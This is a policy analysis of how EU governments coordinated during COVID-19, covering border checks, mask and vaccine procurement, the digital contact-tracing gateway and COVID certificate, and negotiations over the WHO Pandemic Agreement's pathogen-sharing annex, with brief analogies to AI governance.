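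It is doubtful that the checks achieved much. In May 2020 the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC), the EU's disease agency, advised that closing borders could delay a virus only if done early and almost completely, which it thought feasible for places like small, isolated islands. Germany checked its border with Luxembourg for two months, but for the first three weeks people in Luxembourg could avoid the checks by driving through Belgium. In February 2021 Germany imposed strict checks on the Czech border but left the Polish one open, even though there were no checks between Poland and the Czech Republic.

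Governments had to justify their border checks afterwards, and most did so poorly. Hungary called its measures "effective, proportionate and crucial" on the grounds that it had few cases. Spain argued that its controls could count as proportionate given, among other things, what the other countries had done, reasoning by which each closure helps to justify the next.

### What the Commission could compel

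The Commission imposed controls on mask exports within days, while common travel rules took seven months and were still optional. Much of the difference comes from the EU treaties. They give the EU as a whole power over trade with the outside world, so the Commission could issue binding rules for the outer border. Public health belongs to the member states, and the EU may support and coordinate their work. A 2013 law on cross-border health threats gave the EU a few specific tasks, such as monitoring disease and organising joint purchases. Each government decided whether travellers had to take a test or quarantine.

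The Commission could still check whether such restrictions respected the right of EU citizens to move freely, but governments did not have to tell it about them. It could enforce that right only through the slow infringement procedure. The Commission set up a Corona Information Group, which met 33 times between February and September 2020. Members promised to tell the group before they introduced new measures, but several broke this promise.

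The Commission's weak powers explain only part of this, because it also left some of them unused. Governments that bring back Schengen border checks must notify the Commission and show that the checks are a last resort, proportionate and limited in time. The auditors read all 150 notifications from March 2020 to June 2021 and found that none offered enough evidence. The Commission asked for no further information and issued no opinion. Slovenia never notified it of some of its checks, and the Commission told the auditors that it knew of no unreported checks. The Commission had been reluctant to act before the pandemic too. Since 2015, Denmark, Germany, France, Austria and Sweden had kept border checks over migration or terrorism for longer than the two-year limit, by changing the legal ground or declaring the checks new. The Commission considered these checks disproportionate but did not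 take any of the countries to court.

### Counting infections in different ways

The common travel map depended on comparable data, which the EU did not have. In *The EU's response to the COVID-19 pandemic* (2024), the European Court of Auditors explains that confirmed case counts depended heavily on how much each country tested. Testing policies differed between countries and changed over time, so a region that tested widely could look worse than one that hardly tested, even with the same number of people ill. Countries also counted deaths differently, with some recording every death possibly involving COVID-19 and others requiring a positive test.

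The ECDC published the map every week from October 2020 to February 2022 and had to attach several disclaimers. Most member states did not use it for their decisions. The agency had no power to inspect and relied on what national authorities sent. In May 2021, 12 countries were still not supplying the weekly regional figures listed in the recommendation.

Countries had little to gain by counting differently, so the problem was more like a coordination game than like the mask bans. But changing methods in the middle of an emergency was hard. Many national computer systems could not pass data to the EU's automatically, and health departments were overwhelmed at the peaks. Governments made limited use of methods that depend less on testing policy, such as measuring the virus in wastewater or taking regular reports from a fixed sample of doctors. A shared threshold, for travel or anything else,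 needs a shared way of measuring, which is much easier to agree on before an emergency.

### Buying together

The 2013 law let member states buy medical supplies jointly if they wished. The Commission ran four such tenders in the spring of 2020 and signed the first contract, for masks, on 2 April. Twenty-five countries took part in that tender. Under the contracts, countries could order supplies but did not have to, and by the end of June they had ordered 5.5 million masks, a million gloves and 55 ventilators. On 28 May, one member state ordered 3.4 billion masks by itself, about 600 times as many.

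Governments were wary even of sharing information. In April the Commission opened a clearing house where countries could post what they needed and manufacturers what they could supply, but only seven countries had posted any needs by the end of June. Many governments answered the Commission's surveys on shortages only on condition that their replies stayed anonymous and confidential. Over the same period, the EU's common stockpile, started in March, delivered 370,000 masks to six countries, including Italy and Spain.

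The EU went much further with vaccines. Germany, France, Italy and the Netherlands formed their own buying alliance in May 2020, and on 13 June AstraZeneca announced a deal with them for up to 400 million doses. Five days later the EU launched a common purchase, and negotiators for all 27 countries took over the deal. National governments had amended the rules in April so that the Commission could negotiate on their behalf. By November 2021 the Commission had signed contracts worth €71 billion with eight manufacturers for up to 4.6 billion doses.

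The European Court of Auditors' *EU COVID-19 vaccine procurement* (2022) criticises the start of the EU's vaccine procurement. Britain set up its vaccine taskforce on 17 April 2020 and the United States its programme on 15 May, but the EU's negotiators did not start until 18 June. The early EU contracts also dealt poorly with interruptions to supply. Britain had secured priority delivery in four of its five contracts, and American law let the government put its orders ahead of everyone else's. None of the EU's eight advance contracts explicitly gave it priority if worldwide demand exceeded supply.

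In the first quarter of 2021, AstraZeneca delivered 30 million of the 120 million doses it owed the EU. The contract provided no specific remedy, so the Commission sued. In June a Brussels court found that the company had intentionally breached the contract and favoured Britain by not using two of its factories, one Dutch and one British, to supply the EU. It ordered the company to deliver 50 million doses by late September, with a penalty of €10 for each missing dose. The EU had meanwhile introduced export controls on vaccines and used them to block one shipment. Extra deliveries from Pfizer and BioNTech covered the shortfall, but the EU still vaccinated more slowly than Britain and the United States in the first half of the year.

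### Whether culture explains it

Culture did shape parts of the pandemic response. Where employers and colleagues frown on sick days, people with early symptoms may go to work anyway, and a lockdown that relies on them to come forward will work less well. Masks became controversial in some countries but not in others. A government that ignored such attitudes would probably have chosen worse rules for its own people.

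But such habits don't explain the export bans. Germany and Bulgaria imposed theirs four days apart, though they differ in religious tradition and in how much their citizens trust the state. Eighty governments around the world did something similar. The European producers all had factories and feared running out. Germany also lifted its ban after 15 days, when the EU's rules on exports had changed but German culture had not.

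Hungary is perhaps the best case for a cultural, or at least a political, explanation. In September 2020 it closed its borders to foreigners but admitted Czechs, Poles and Slovaks who tested negative, regardless of how the pandemic in their countries compared with that elsewhere. Their countries are Hungary's partners in the Visegrad group, a regional alliance. The exemption shows whom the government preferred to let in, but not why 13 other member states also restored border checks.

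Shared courts and treaties did not prevent defection either. EU members had more of both than the signatories to an AI treaty are likely to have, yet they put themselves first as soon as supplies ran short, even though they knew they would have to deal with one another for decades.

### Whether the EU recovered faster

Defenders of the EU can reply that states without such institutions would have taken longer to resume cooperation. Three weeks is a short time for a trade conflict in an emergency. In another review, covered by EU Reporter, the auditors attributed the early disarray partly to a lack of preparation and of initial consensus on a common response, and judged that cooperation seemed to have improved "after a difficult start". The vaccine purchase is the best evidence for the defenders' reply. Without the EU, the four countries in the alliance would presumably have kept their deal,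 and the other 23 would have had to find their own. By the end of 2021 the EU countries had received nearly 952 million doses and had fully vaccinated 80% of adults.

The evidence for this reply is weaker than it needs to be. In their work on vaccines, the auditors found that the EU was slower than Britain and the United States, each a single state with a single buyer. The relevant comparison here is with 27 separate governments and no Commission, and the auditors' finding provides little evidence about that. The World Trade Organization's count shows how common export bans were, but not how long other countries kept theirs.

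EU governments reopened trade in masks within weeks but still disagreed about travellers more than a year later. For masks and vaccines, the Commission could issue a binding rule or sign a contract on behalf of all members, but it could only make recommendations on travel. These legal powers probably don't explain the whole difference, because closing borders to travellers may also have been more popular at home than banning mask exports. Governments that wanted a similar recovery in a conflict over AI chips, for example, would need a shared authority that could control exports or buy on behalf of them all, which the United States and China do not have.

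In 2021 the Commission created a new department for health emergencies, and in 2022 legislators replaced the 2013 law and widened the ECDC's mandate. In their 2024 report the auditors found that these changes filled some of the gaps but made the system more complicated, as the new department's responsibilities partly overlap with those of the existing agencies.

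## The European Union's four digital tools for pandemic travel

While each government was deciding for itself whom to let in, the European Commission built four digital tools to make travel within the EU easier. The European Court of Auditors' *Tools facilitating travel within the EU* (2023) examines all four, so their results can be compared. The Commission offered the tools to the same 27 countries, during the same pandemic and under the same treaties and data protection law. All 27 countries used one tool, and the other three had little effect.

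The tools cost the EU €71 million. The contact-tracing gateway connected national apps that warned people who had been close to someone infected. The digital passenger locator form collected travellers' contact details so that health officials could warn anyone who had sat near an infected passenger. An exchange platform let officials send these forms to other countries. The EU Digital COVID Certificate showed that its holder had been vaccinated, had recently tested negative or had previously been infected.

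| | Tracing gateway | Locator form | Exchange platform | COVID certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU funding** | €16.8 million | €1.3 million | €2.9 million | €50 million |
| **First use** | October 2020 | May 2021 | July 2021 | June 2021 |
| **EU members using it** | 18 | 4 | 5 | 27 |
| **Extent of use** | 83% of the data from Germany | nearly 27 million forms, 92% from Italy | 256 forms, 255 from Spain | over 1.7 billion certificates |
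| **Duty on members** | none | none | none | to accept one another's certificates |

### How an app finds a contact

A tracing app has to work out that two strangers sat near each other on a train, ideally without revealing who they were. Troncoso, Payer and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing*, described a method known as DP-3T. Its simplest version has five steps:

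1. Each day the phone makes a secret number, the seed, by putting the previous day's seed through a hash function, a calculation that is easy to do and practically impossible to reverse.
2. From the seed it computes a list of random-looking identifiers, one for each short period of the day. With periods of 15 minutes there are 96. The phone broadcasts them over Bluetooth in random order, and changes them so often that it is hard to follow anyone by their signal.
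3. Other phones nearby store each identifier they receive, with the date and the strength of the signal, which indicates distance. They delete these records after 14 days.
4. If the owner tests positive, the health authority lets her phone upload the seed for the first day on which she was contagious. The phone then starts again with a new random seed.
5. All the other phones regularly download the uploaded seeds, recompute the identifiers and look for them among those they have stored. If the contact was close and long enough, the phone warns its owner.

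The server therefore receives the seeds of infected users but no record of whom they met. Anyone with Monday's seed can compute the identifiers for Tuesday but not for Sunday, because nobody can reverse the hash function.

DP-3T is called decentralised because each phone does its own matching, whereas in a centralised system a server run by the health authority does it. When someone tests positive, their phone uploads the identifiers it has received from other phones. The server knows or can work out which phones sent them, and warns those phones. This gives the authority data it would not get under DP-3T, such as how many contacts infected people have and how many of those contacts the system warns. But users have to trust the authority. In the centralised design of PEPP-PT, a European research project, the health authority generated the identifiers. According to *SpreadMeNot* (2020), a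 paper on a competing protocol, anyone who obtained the authority's keys could track every user.

Decentralised systems have their own privacy problem. *Privacy-Preserving Contact Tracing* (2020) cites Vaudenay's argument that decentralisation creates new ways to attack privacy, and concludes that DP-3T leaks too much about infected users. Since anyone can download infected users' seeds, a neighbour with a Bluetooth receiver by the front door could record who passes and later find out which of them was infected. Troncoso and colleagues accept that such tracking is possible within a small area, and offer two other versions that make it harder but use more data.

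Both camps claimed to protect privacy, and PEPP-PT's full name includes "Privacy-Preserving". Decentralised systems protect users best from the state, while centralised ones protect them best from other users. In AGIDE's terms, the camps shared a value but told different stories about where the threat to it comes from.

### Apple and Google settle the matter

In *Governing digital crisis responses*, Buesching, Steininger and Veit (2022) traced how Europe chose between the two designs. They interviewed people behind a private German tracing app, a Google manager, and one person each from the German parliament and health ministry. In April 2020 Germany, France and England favoured a centralised system because they wanted data on the epidemic. Switzerland and Austria preferred DP-3T because of privacy concerns.

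Apple had more influence over the outcome than any of these governments. To save battery and protect privacy, iPhones stopped apps from using Bluetooth in the background. Singapore's app, the first of its kind, therefore worked on an iPhone only if the owner kept the phone unlocked with the app open. On 10 April Apple and Google announced their own tracing system, which resembled DP-3T and would run in the background on both companies' phones. Only decentralised apps that collected no location data and were backed by a public health authority could use it, and generally only one app per country.

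France publicly asked Apple and Google to change their rules, and Apple did not. The German official told Buesching and colleagues that Apple did not expect Germany to misuse a centralised app, but feared that other states would turn such apps into surveillance tools if it opened the system to them. Apple thus applied one rule to every country, based on what the worst government might do, and made no exception for those with independent courts and data protection authorities. The French data protection authority had found the French design compatible with European law.

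In mid-April the German government announced that it would build on PEPP-PT, but on 26 April it switched to the Apple and Google system. "We really didn't have any other alternative", the official said. England tried to get around Apple's restriction with its own app, then gave up and adopted the companies' system too.

National attitudes to privacy and the state only partly explain these choices. The interviewee from the German parliament said members would accept a less effective app to avoid a data protection problem. About 300 scientists had criticised centralised designs in an open letter, and German digital rights groups, including the hackers' association Chaos Computer Club, wrote to the health minister. But Germans held the same views two weeks earlier, when their government was backing the centralised design. Apple's rules changed the government's options, and the protests made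 it easier for the government to give way. The ministry also asked users to donate data and answer surveys, as a substitute for the data it had wanted.

In France the government's attitude mattered more. The junior minister for digital affairs argued that sovereign states must decide for themselves how to handle the pandemic. This is a claim to digital sovereignty, the right of a state or people to decide for itself about the data, technology and rules it uses. France kept its centralised app and accepted that it would work badly on iPhones. In its first three weeks the app was downloaded 1.9 million times and sent 13 warnings.

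*Sovereignty in the Digital and Contact Tracing Apps* (Tretter, 2022) reviewed 28 publications on the subject and found three rival claimants to sovereignty: states, technology companies and individuals. None of them fully prevails. The French case fits this, since Apple decided what would run smoothly on its phones, the government decided which app to offer, and most of the French decided not to install it in its first weeks.

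Within weeks, Apple and Google solved a coordination problem that governments might have argued over for months. In *One year under COVID-19 contact tracing apps*, a report for two civil liberties groups, Massé, Reich and Simon credit the companies' privacy standards with helping to prevent mass surveillance. But they object that unelected companies made a decision that belonged to governments, and that outsiders cannot fully audit the companies' systems. In 2021 the companies blocked an update to the English app that would have let users upload a list of venues they had visited. The German official said Apple also resisted adding venue check-ins and vaccination certificates to Germany's app.

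### Why some apps could not join

The gateway passed on the keys of infected people, which other phones could use to recompute the identifiers. If a German tested positive, his keys went from the German server to the gateway, then to the servers of other participating countries, and then to their users' phones. A Dutch woman who had sat next to him would get a warning from her Dutch app. Each country kept its own app.

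The French app could not take part. Suppose the woman on the train is French. Her app leaves the matching to a server in France, so it cannot use the German man's keys when they arrive. If she is the one who tests positive, her phone can report only the identifiers it has received. Even if it had recorded his, the French server could not tell whose they were, because his phone generated them itself. To connect the two systems, either France would have had to abandon its design and publish the keys of its infected users, or Germany would have had to abandon its own and tell a server which identifiers belonged to whom.

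At its peak the gateway linked 18 EU members and Norway. Seven of the nine EU members that never joined had no national tracing app of this kind to connect, according to the European Data Journalism Network's *EU Track and Trace*. Massé and colleagues list Hungary with France as a country with a centralised app, but the journalists found only private initiatives there, without lasting state support. Portugal had an app and did not connect it. Incompatible designs therefore kept out France and perhaps Hungary, while lack of interest kept out more countries.

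App use varied widely among the connected countries. The European Court of Auditors reports that downloads equalled 56% of the population in Finland, 50% in Ireland and 34% in Germany, but only 5% in Poland and 3% in Croatia. An app can record a meeting only if both people have one, so the download rates for their countries must be multiplied. If downloads were spread evenly through each population, two Finns who met would both have had the app 31% of the time, but a German and a Pole only 1.7% of the time. The real figures must be lower, because many people stopped using the app after downloading it.

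Four of the five countries with the lowest download rates were in Central and Eastern Europe (Croatia, Poland, Lithuania and the Czech Republic), and the fifth was Cyprus. This roughly fits AGIDE's description of a region where people distrust the state, but Slovenia and Latvia had the same rate as Italy, 19%. Massé and colleagues attribute differences in uptake partly to government conduct. The governments of Ireland, Finland, Denmark and Germany published the source code and held public debates. People there may already have trusted the authorities, so it is hard to say how much this openness increased uptake. Countries could also adapt the common system to local habits. *Digital Contact Tracing Against COVID-19 in Europe* describes how Ireland's app let users leave a phone number so that the health service could call them after a contact.

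By May 2022 Germany, with less than a fifth of the EU's population, had contributed 83% of the 55 million keys on the gateway. Denmark had contributed 9%, the Netherlands 3%, and no other country more than about 1%. Because one infected person can upload a key for each of 14 days, the keys may represent as few as four million people.

### Whether tracing apps did much good

The gateway's low number of users matters little if the apps barely slowed the virus. The European Data Journalism Network calculated that by November 2021 people had reported 1.82 million infections through the apps, about 5% of confirmed cases in the countries with data. Member states had spent nearly €106 million on developing the apps, almost two thirds of it in Germany. Croatia's app registered 77 cases, at an average cost of €1,683 each.

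Results were better where more people took part. Danish users reported 26% of their country's cases, Finns 16% and Germans 14%. The journalists also cite a University of Oxford estimate that the British app, which ran on Apple and Google's system, prevented between 200,000 and 900,000 infections from October to December 2020. The estimate is uncertain, but even the lower figure is considerable.

Privacy protection makes the apps' effect hard to measure. Parliamentarians at the Council of Europe (2022) noted that evidence of the apps' effectiveness "remains relatively limited", and that the rules on consent kept researchers from the data they needed. The European Commission's *Digital contact tracing study*, carried out by the research firm empirica in 2022, compared 27 countries. It suggested that warnings could lead more people to get tested, and sooner, in some of them, according to Tjon-A-Meeuw,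 writing for the University of Zurich. This does not show that the apps stopped many infections.

The gateway's effect is even harder to measure, because phones do the matching and no server records how many travellers received a warning. The European Commission's *Feasibility study on digital technology for cross-border contact tracing* reports that large-scale tracing across borders ran through an older channel, the EU's Early Warning and Response System, in which officials message one another about cases. France therefore probably lost little by staying out of the gateway, so the case is a weak guide to agreements where one country's absence does real damage.

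### A form that came too late

The locator form failed because of delay and competing national forms. A group of experts proposed a digital EU form at the end of April 2020, but talks between the Commission and member states dragged on, and the proposal was not accepted until August. By then Spain, Greece and Ireland had their own forms. Italy became the first country to use the EU form in May 2021, and Malta, Slovenia and France followed. Seventeen countries kept their national forms.

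Eleven of the governments that replied to the auditors' survey said they did not use the EU form. Just under half of these cited data protection and other legal concerns. Three said their own forms suited their needs and they saw no advantage in changing. Unlike with the gateway, countries had to give up their own design to use the EU form, and those that had already paid for one had little reason to switch.

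Any national system could connect to the exchange platform, but it carried only three forms in 2021 and 253 in the first two months of 2022. The platform cost the EU €2.9 million, or more than €11,000 per form. Italy was connected and had collected 24.7 million forms by February 2022, but it sent at most one of them through the platform.

One reason may be that the country sending a form does the work and takes the legal risk, while people in another country benefit. This resembles a small-scale prisoner's dilemma. The older warning system may also have worked well enough. The Commission had consulted member states in detail on the gateway and the certificate but not on the form or the platform, so it may have built two tools that few governments wanted.

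### How the certificate worked

When a woman is vaccinated in Lisbon, the clinic uses a national system to issue her a certificate, on paper or on her phone, with a QR code that holds her vaccination details. If she then flies to Vienna, an Austrian scanner can read the code because all the participating countries use the same format.

The Portuguese authority signs the code with a private key, a number that only it holds. The matching public key lets anyone check that the signature came from that authority and that nobody has altered the details since. Portugal sends its public key to an EU gateway, and Austria collects it from there. An official in Vienna scans the code, and the scanner uses that key to check the signature. The woman's medical data stay in the Portuguese system and on the certificate she carries. The gateway handles only keys and, later, lists of revoked certificates.

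Each government decided whether to ask travellers for proof of vaccination, a negative test or recovery, and some also required certificates in restaurants and theatres. But a government that asked travellers for proof had to accept EU Digital COVID Certificates from every other member state. The EU thus standardised the document and made the national systems interoperable, but each government still decided how cautious to be.

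The regulation also required governments to tell the Commission and one another before imposing further restrictions, and to give the reasons, scope and duration. By March 2022, 13 governments had done so. In 2020 they had no such duty for tests and quarantine.

The certificate also avoided the problem of incomparable infection figures. Until July 2021, entry conditions depended mostly on the region a traveller came from, and therefore on how much that region tested. After that, they depended mainly on whether the traveller held a valid certificate. On 21 June, only one member state freely admitted travellers from high-risk parts of the EU, and 11 freely admitted those from low-risk parts. According to the auditors, all member states had lifted restrictions for EU citizens with certificates within a month of the regulation taking effect.

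The certificate did not cause all of that improvement. Summer was beginning, and by late July at least 70% of adults in the EU had received a first vaccine dose, so governments would probably have eased their rules anyway. Of the 13 governments that answered the auditors' survey, 12 said the certificate had helped to coordinate restrictions, but 14 did not answer. The evidence for a common effect is that the change was fast and uniform, after a year in which voluntary recommendations had failed to make changes either fast or uniform.

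The system was only as reliable as its least careful issuer. The Commission could not inspect national systems and relied on countries' own answers to questionnaires. In one country outside the EU, intruders got into the national system and produced a few forged certificates. A dishonest clinic employee could also issue a false certificate with a valid signature. When a country discovered forgeries, it had to warn the others, and officials struggled to find the right person to call. The Commission published a common method for sharing lists of revoked certificates only in March 2022, and using it was optional. A scheme in which countries accepted one another's safety tests of AI systems would have the same weakness, because a signature proves who ran a test but not how well they ran it.

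### Why only the certificate succeeded

Legal obligation seems to explain only part of the certificate's uptake. It was the only one of the four tools that members had to accept, and the EU passed the regulation in under three months, compared with an average of almost 18 for a first-reading agreement. But seven countries began using the certificate a month before the regulation took effect, and by July 2022, 45 countries and territories outside the EU had joined without being required to.

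Mutual recognition, which let each country keep its own system, cannot be the whole explanation either. The tracing gateway and the exchange platform also left national systems in place, and few people used either one. The locator form, which did not leave them in place, had the fewest member states. Letting countries keep their own systems may make it easier for them to join, but they still need a reason to take part.

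The certificate and the form differed in timing. Estonia showed other governments a digital vaccination certificate in November 2020, and they agreed on the basic features in January 2021, a month after vaccinations began and before most countries had a system of their own that they would want to keep. But being on time was not enough, since the tracing gateway was also ready within seven months of the start of the pandemic. The gateway did help the certificate indirectly, because the Commission reused what it had learned from building it.

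Money may have played a part. By March 2022 the EU had given member states €16.7 million in grants for their certificate systems, while 13 countries had asked for only about €2 million to adapt their tracing apps to the gateway. But the certificate also took more work, and governments with no interest in a tool were unlikely to apply for money to connect to it.

The best-supported explanation is that the certificate gave travellers a visible benefit, because it let them skip a test or a quarantine. A tracing app mostly protects other people, and using it may lead to an instruction to stay at home. Filling in the locator form was a chore. The French app is a useful comparison because the government, the public and the reputation for poor privacy stayed the same while the app's function changed. It struggled as a tracing app, but according to Buesching and colleagues it succeeded once users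 could keep their test and vaccination certificates in it. Part of that success came from compulsion, though, where people needed a certificate to enter a restaurant.

The certificate's benefit to travellers depended on the legal duty to accept it, which meant they could rely on it abroad. That duty also made joining attractive to countries outside the EU, whose citizens wanted to travel to the EU. Travellers carried their own data across borders, so governments did not have to do each other favours, as they did with the exchange platform. The certificate was the only tool with both a legal duty and a visible benefit, and with only four tools to compare, it is impossible to say whether either would have been enough alone.

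### What became of the tools

Countries began leaving the tracing gateway at the end of 2021, and the last had disconnected by February 2023, according to the European Commission's *COVID-19 contact tracing and warning apps*. The Commission and the EU's disease agency kept a procedure for restarting it. The certificate's legal basis expired in June 2023, and the Commission had told the auditors that restarting the system at short notice would be extremely difficult. In the Council of the European Union's *Council conclusions on ECA SR No 1/2023* (2023), governments invited the Commission to look for other suitable uses for the system's infrastructure.

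In June 2023 the Commission and the World Health Organization (WHO) announced that the WHO would use the EU's system as the basis of a global network for verifying health documents. The network adopted the EU's method of checking certificates but not its requirement to accept them.

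## The WHO Pandemic Agreement

On 20 May 2025 the WHO's member states, meeting as the World Health Assembly, adopted the Pandemic Agreement, the main attempt so far to address the failures of the COVID-19 response through international law. It is only the second treaty the Assembly has adopted, after a convention on tobacco in 2003. Governments began the process in late 2021 and negotiated for three years. In the preamble they express deep concern at the inequities that kept countries from getting vaccines, tests and medicines in time. Eighteen months after the adoption, no country can sign the treaty because governments still disagree about its central exchange, in which countries would share samples and genetic data of dangerous pathogens and manufacturers would share some of the products they develop from them.

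### The vote

Most governments had hoped to adopt the text by consensus, but Slovakia demanded a vote in committee the day before. According to *WHO* (2025), a report by Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, 124 countries voted in favour, none voted against, 11 abstained and 46 were absent. The text needed 83 votes to pass. The network's sources said the abstaining countries were Bulgaria, Guatemala, Iran, Israel, Italy, Jamaica, the Netherlands, Paraguay, Poland, Russia and Slovakia.

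The 11 countries that abstained had conflicting reasons. Italy wanted to reaffirm state sovereignty in public health. Iran complained that the text did not oblige anyone to share medical products or technology. Russia spoke of attempts to turn the agreement into a tool of coercion and of lobbying for some countries' industries. Poland had not finished its domestic review. Five of the 11 belonged to the EU, which had pushed hard for a quick conclusion.

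The United States did not vote. In January 2025 President Trump had ordered the country to leave the WHO and stop negotiating the treaty. According to Pharmaceutical Technology, this was the first Assembly to which the country sent no delegates.

Slovakia's prime minister had presented the vote as a matter of democracy, but his government also made a legal point that was hard to dismiss. Article 12 refers to an annex on the exchange of pathogens and products, which is part of the treaty but had not been written. No state can sign until the Assembly adopts this annex. The treaty then enters into force 30 days after the sixtieth state or regional organisation ratifies it. Greenup and Morich (2025), in *The Pandemic Agreement Is Adopted*, expected that this could take years. The annex was due in May 2026, but on 22 May the Assembly gave the negotiators another year. If a pandemic began before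 the treaty entered into force, governments would have only the Assembly's request to apply the relevant provisions voluntarily.

### Duties and their qualifiers

The treaty's 35 articles cover the whole course of a pandemic (WHO, 2025). To prevent one, each party must draw up and carry out national plans that address, among other things, the spread of disease from animals to people, laboratory safety, routine vaccination and the early detection of outbreaks. This duty is "subject to the availability of resources", and each country carries it out in line with its own laws and circumstances.

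The qualifiers reflect a dispute over money. According to GHTC (2025), the United States and the EU sought ambitious duties to watch for new diseases, and the Africa Group resisted because of the cost and because it thought the burden unfair. A good surveillance system in a poor country also protects richer countries by giving them earlier warning. Poorer countries asked for resources to carry out the new duties, but the text did not fully settle the matter.

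The same wording leaves room for cultural difference. For example, when governments regulate contact between people and animals, they are to recognise the importance of protecting communities' livelihoods and food security, which matters wherever people hunt or buy live animals at markets. The preamble also acknowledges the culture and traditional medicine of Indigenous peoples. None of the reasons reported for states' abstentions concerned provisions like these.

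The treaty would set up a global supply network under the WHO to estimate needs, help countries buy, coordinate stockpiles and work to remove barriers to delivery. The parties would settle its structure at their first conference. The text is much weaker on export bans, where the parties "recognize the importance" of keeping emergency trade measures targeted, proportionate, transparent and temporary. Germany could have defended its mask ban as temporary under this wording. Governments "should avoid" unnecessarily large national stockpiles, and each must "consider" setting aside part of what it buys for countries in difficulty, but can decide against it.

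Developing countries also wanted manufacturers to share the technology for making vaccines and medicines. Dawn reported that negotiators resolved this dispute by adding that any transfer must be "mutually agreed", which a footnote defines as willingly undertaken. Third World Resurgence objects that, apart from the pending annex, the agreement relies heavily on voluntary commitments, and the wording on technology and trade supports this criticism.

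### Samples in exchange for vaccines

Article 12 contains the treaty's most precise commitment, which applies to companies. When doctors in one country find a new virus, its laboratories share samples and the virus's genetic sequence through a system that the WHO coordinates, and manufacturers elsewhere use them to develop vaccines, medicines and tests. Manufacturers that take part will sign binding contracts with the WHO. If the WHO declares a pandemic emergency, each of them gives the WHO rapid access to a share of its production of these products, with a target of 20%. The company donates at least 10% of its production and reserves the rest of the WHO's share at affordable prices.

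A company that made 100 million doses a month would thus offer the WHO 20 million, at least 10 million of them free, and sell the other 80 million as it liked. Because the percentages apply to production in real time, the WHO would get its share from the first month onward, and it would distribute the doses according to risk and need. However, 20% is a target, the annex has yet to define a "participating manufacturer", and for lesser international emergencies Article 12 provides only for "options" on access.

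The bargain grew out of an older grievance. In 2007 Indonesia withheld samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus because foreign companies could turn them into vaccines that Indonesians might not be able to afford. The dispute led to a 2011 WHO framework under which countries share influenza viruses and manufacturers contribute in return. At the 2025 Assembly, South Africa, speaking for the Africa Group, said the region had shared its pathogens "often without equitable returns". The group had wanted a higher percentage and accepted 20% as a first step. Its complaint closely resembles the Coloniality pattern that Wendehorst and colleagues found in talk about digital technology.

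The exchange works only if manufacturers need what the system offers. In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, a briefing from the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International, Love (2026) doubts that they do. Companies can often get a pathogen or its sequence from another source, and tracing which sequence went into which product may be technically impractical. Love also fears that conditions on access would hinder the scientific collaboration needed for a quick response. He proposes that governments enforce benefit sharing when they authorise and buy the products, because a company cannot sell a vaccine without a government's cooperation.

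Pakistan, speaking for the eastern Mediterranean countries, answered the first of these points in November 2026. It argued that availability somewhere is not the same as timely, lawful and traceable access, and that countries will share quickly once they can see what they will get in return. This is plausible for the first days of an outbreak, when only one or two countries may have the virus, but less so a few weeks later, when it has spread and many laboratories have sequenced it. Love's alternative has firmer leverage, but the governments with the most leverage are those with the largest markets. They would have to use it to benefit other countries during an emergency, which few governments were willing to do in 2020.

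### Who wants what from the annex

By July 2026 the negotiators had two models before them, which Buder (2026) compares in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, a report for Germany's Konrad Adenauer Foundation. In the Africa Group's federated model, countries or regions keep control of the samples and raw data, users get access through a network of national and regional institutions, and companies accept binding terms early on. The EU's hybrid model links existing laboratories and databases through common rules and gives different users different kinds of access. Both models have a laboratory network under the WHO, recognised databases, binding contracts and a permanent identifier that lets others trace each sample.

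The dispute over contracts is about their timing and content. In December 2025 more than 80 states, most of them from the Africa Group and the Group for Equity (33 mainly developing countries, including China, India, Brazil and Indonesia), submitted draft standard contracts that would tie access to benefits from the outset. The EU and other industrialised countries objected to terms that would apply in full to every user from the earliest research. They argued that such terms could slow research, burden small companies and drive scientists and firms to work around the system. The annex could instead set only minimum requirements and let the WHO negotiate with each manufacturer later.

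Nearly every regional bloc that spoke at the September round asked for standard contracts, according to *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026). The EU's chief negotiator, Americo Zampetti, has called this a "transactional approach". *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’* (Cullinan, 2026) reported that he had also warned a few days earlier that polarisation over access to pathogens could derail the treaty. Indonesia replied that there was nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side had committed to. Guyana, speaking for several Caribbean states, did not want to rely on ad hoc negotiations during a pandemic. The EU's own dispute with AstraZeneca over missing doses supports Guyana's position.

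The manufacturers' home countries worry instead that companies will not take part. In 2025 Japan warned that an annex that made no scientific or economic sense would leave the treaty without manufacturers' support, "a castle in the air", and Switzerland asked for voluntary approaches. Companies are not parties to the treaty, and if too few of them sign contracts, the 20% share will amount to little. But a lenient system that every company joined might give poorer countries little more than they got in 2021. Nobody has tested either system in a pandemic, so both sides are guessing how companies would behave.

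Basic terms were also unsettled in the autumn. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO*, described talks in September about what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential", which laboratories and databases should take part, and to whom an advisory group should report. At the opening of the ninth round, the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told delegates that they did not need "a perfect system for all time", as Cullinan (2026) reported in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*. The round ended on 13 November without agreement, though its Brazilian co-chair, Tovar da Silva Nunes, reported considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Further rounds are due in January, February and March 2027, before the Assembly's new deadline in May. When it extended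 the talks, the Assembly explicitly included binding contracts in the negotiators' task, which makes a purely voluntary scheme unlikely.

### What the WHO may not do

Under Article 22, nothing in the treaty gives the WHO's secretariat, including its director-general, authority to "direct, order, alter or otherwise prescribe" national law or policy. For example, the WHO cannot require a country to ban or accept travellers, impose vaccination or lock down.

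The secretariat had no such powers before, and no other article would have given it any. The clause responded to widespread fears that the treaty would shift power to the WHO. PAHO (2025), the WHO's regional organisation for the Americas, quoted it when it announced the treaty's adoption. Slovakia and Italy still raised concerns about sovereignty at the vote, but without the clause more governments might have had trouble defending the treaty at home.

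The clause weakens enforcement little, because it limits the secretariat and leaves the parties' duties to one another in place. But other articles provide almost no means of enforcing those duties. Under the WHO text, the parties would approve a mechanism for implementation only at their second conference. That mechanism must be "non-adversarial, non-punitive" and can make only non-binding recommendations. A dispute between parties goes to arbitration only if both agree in writing. A party may leave two years after the treaty enters into force for it, with a year's notice.

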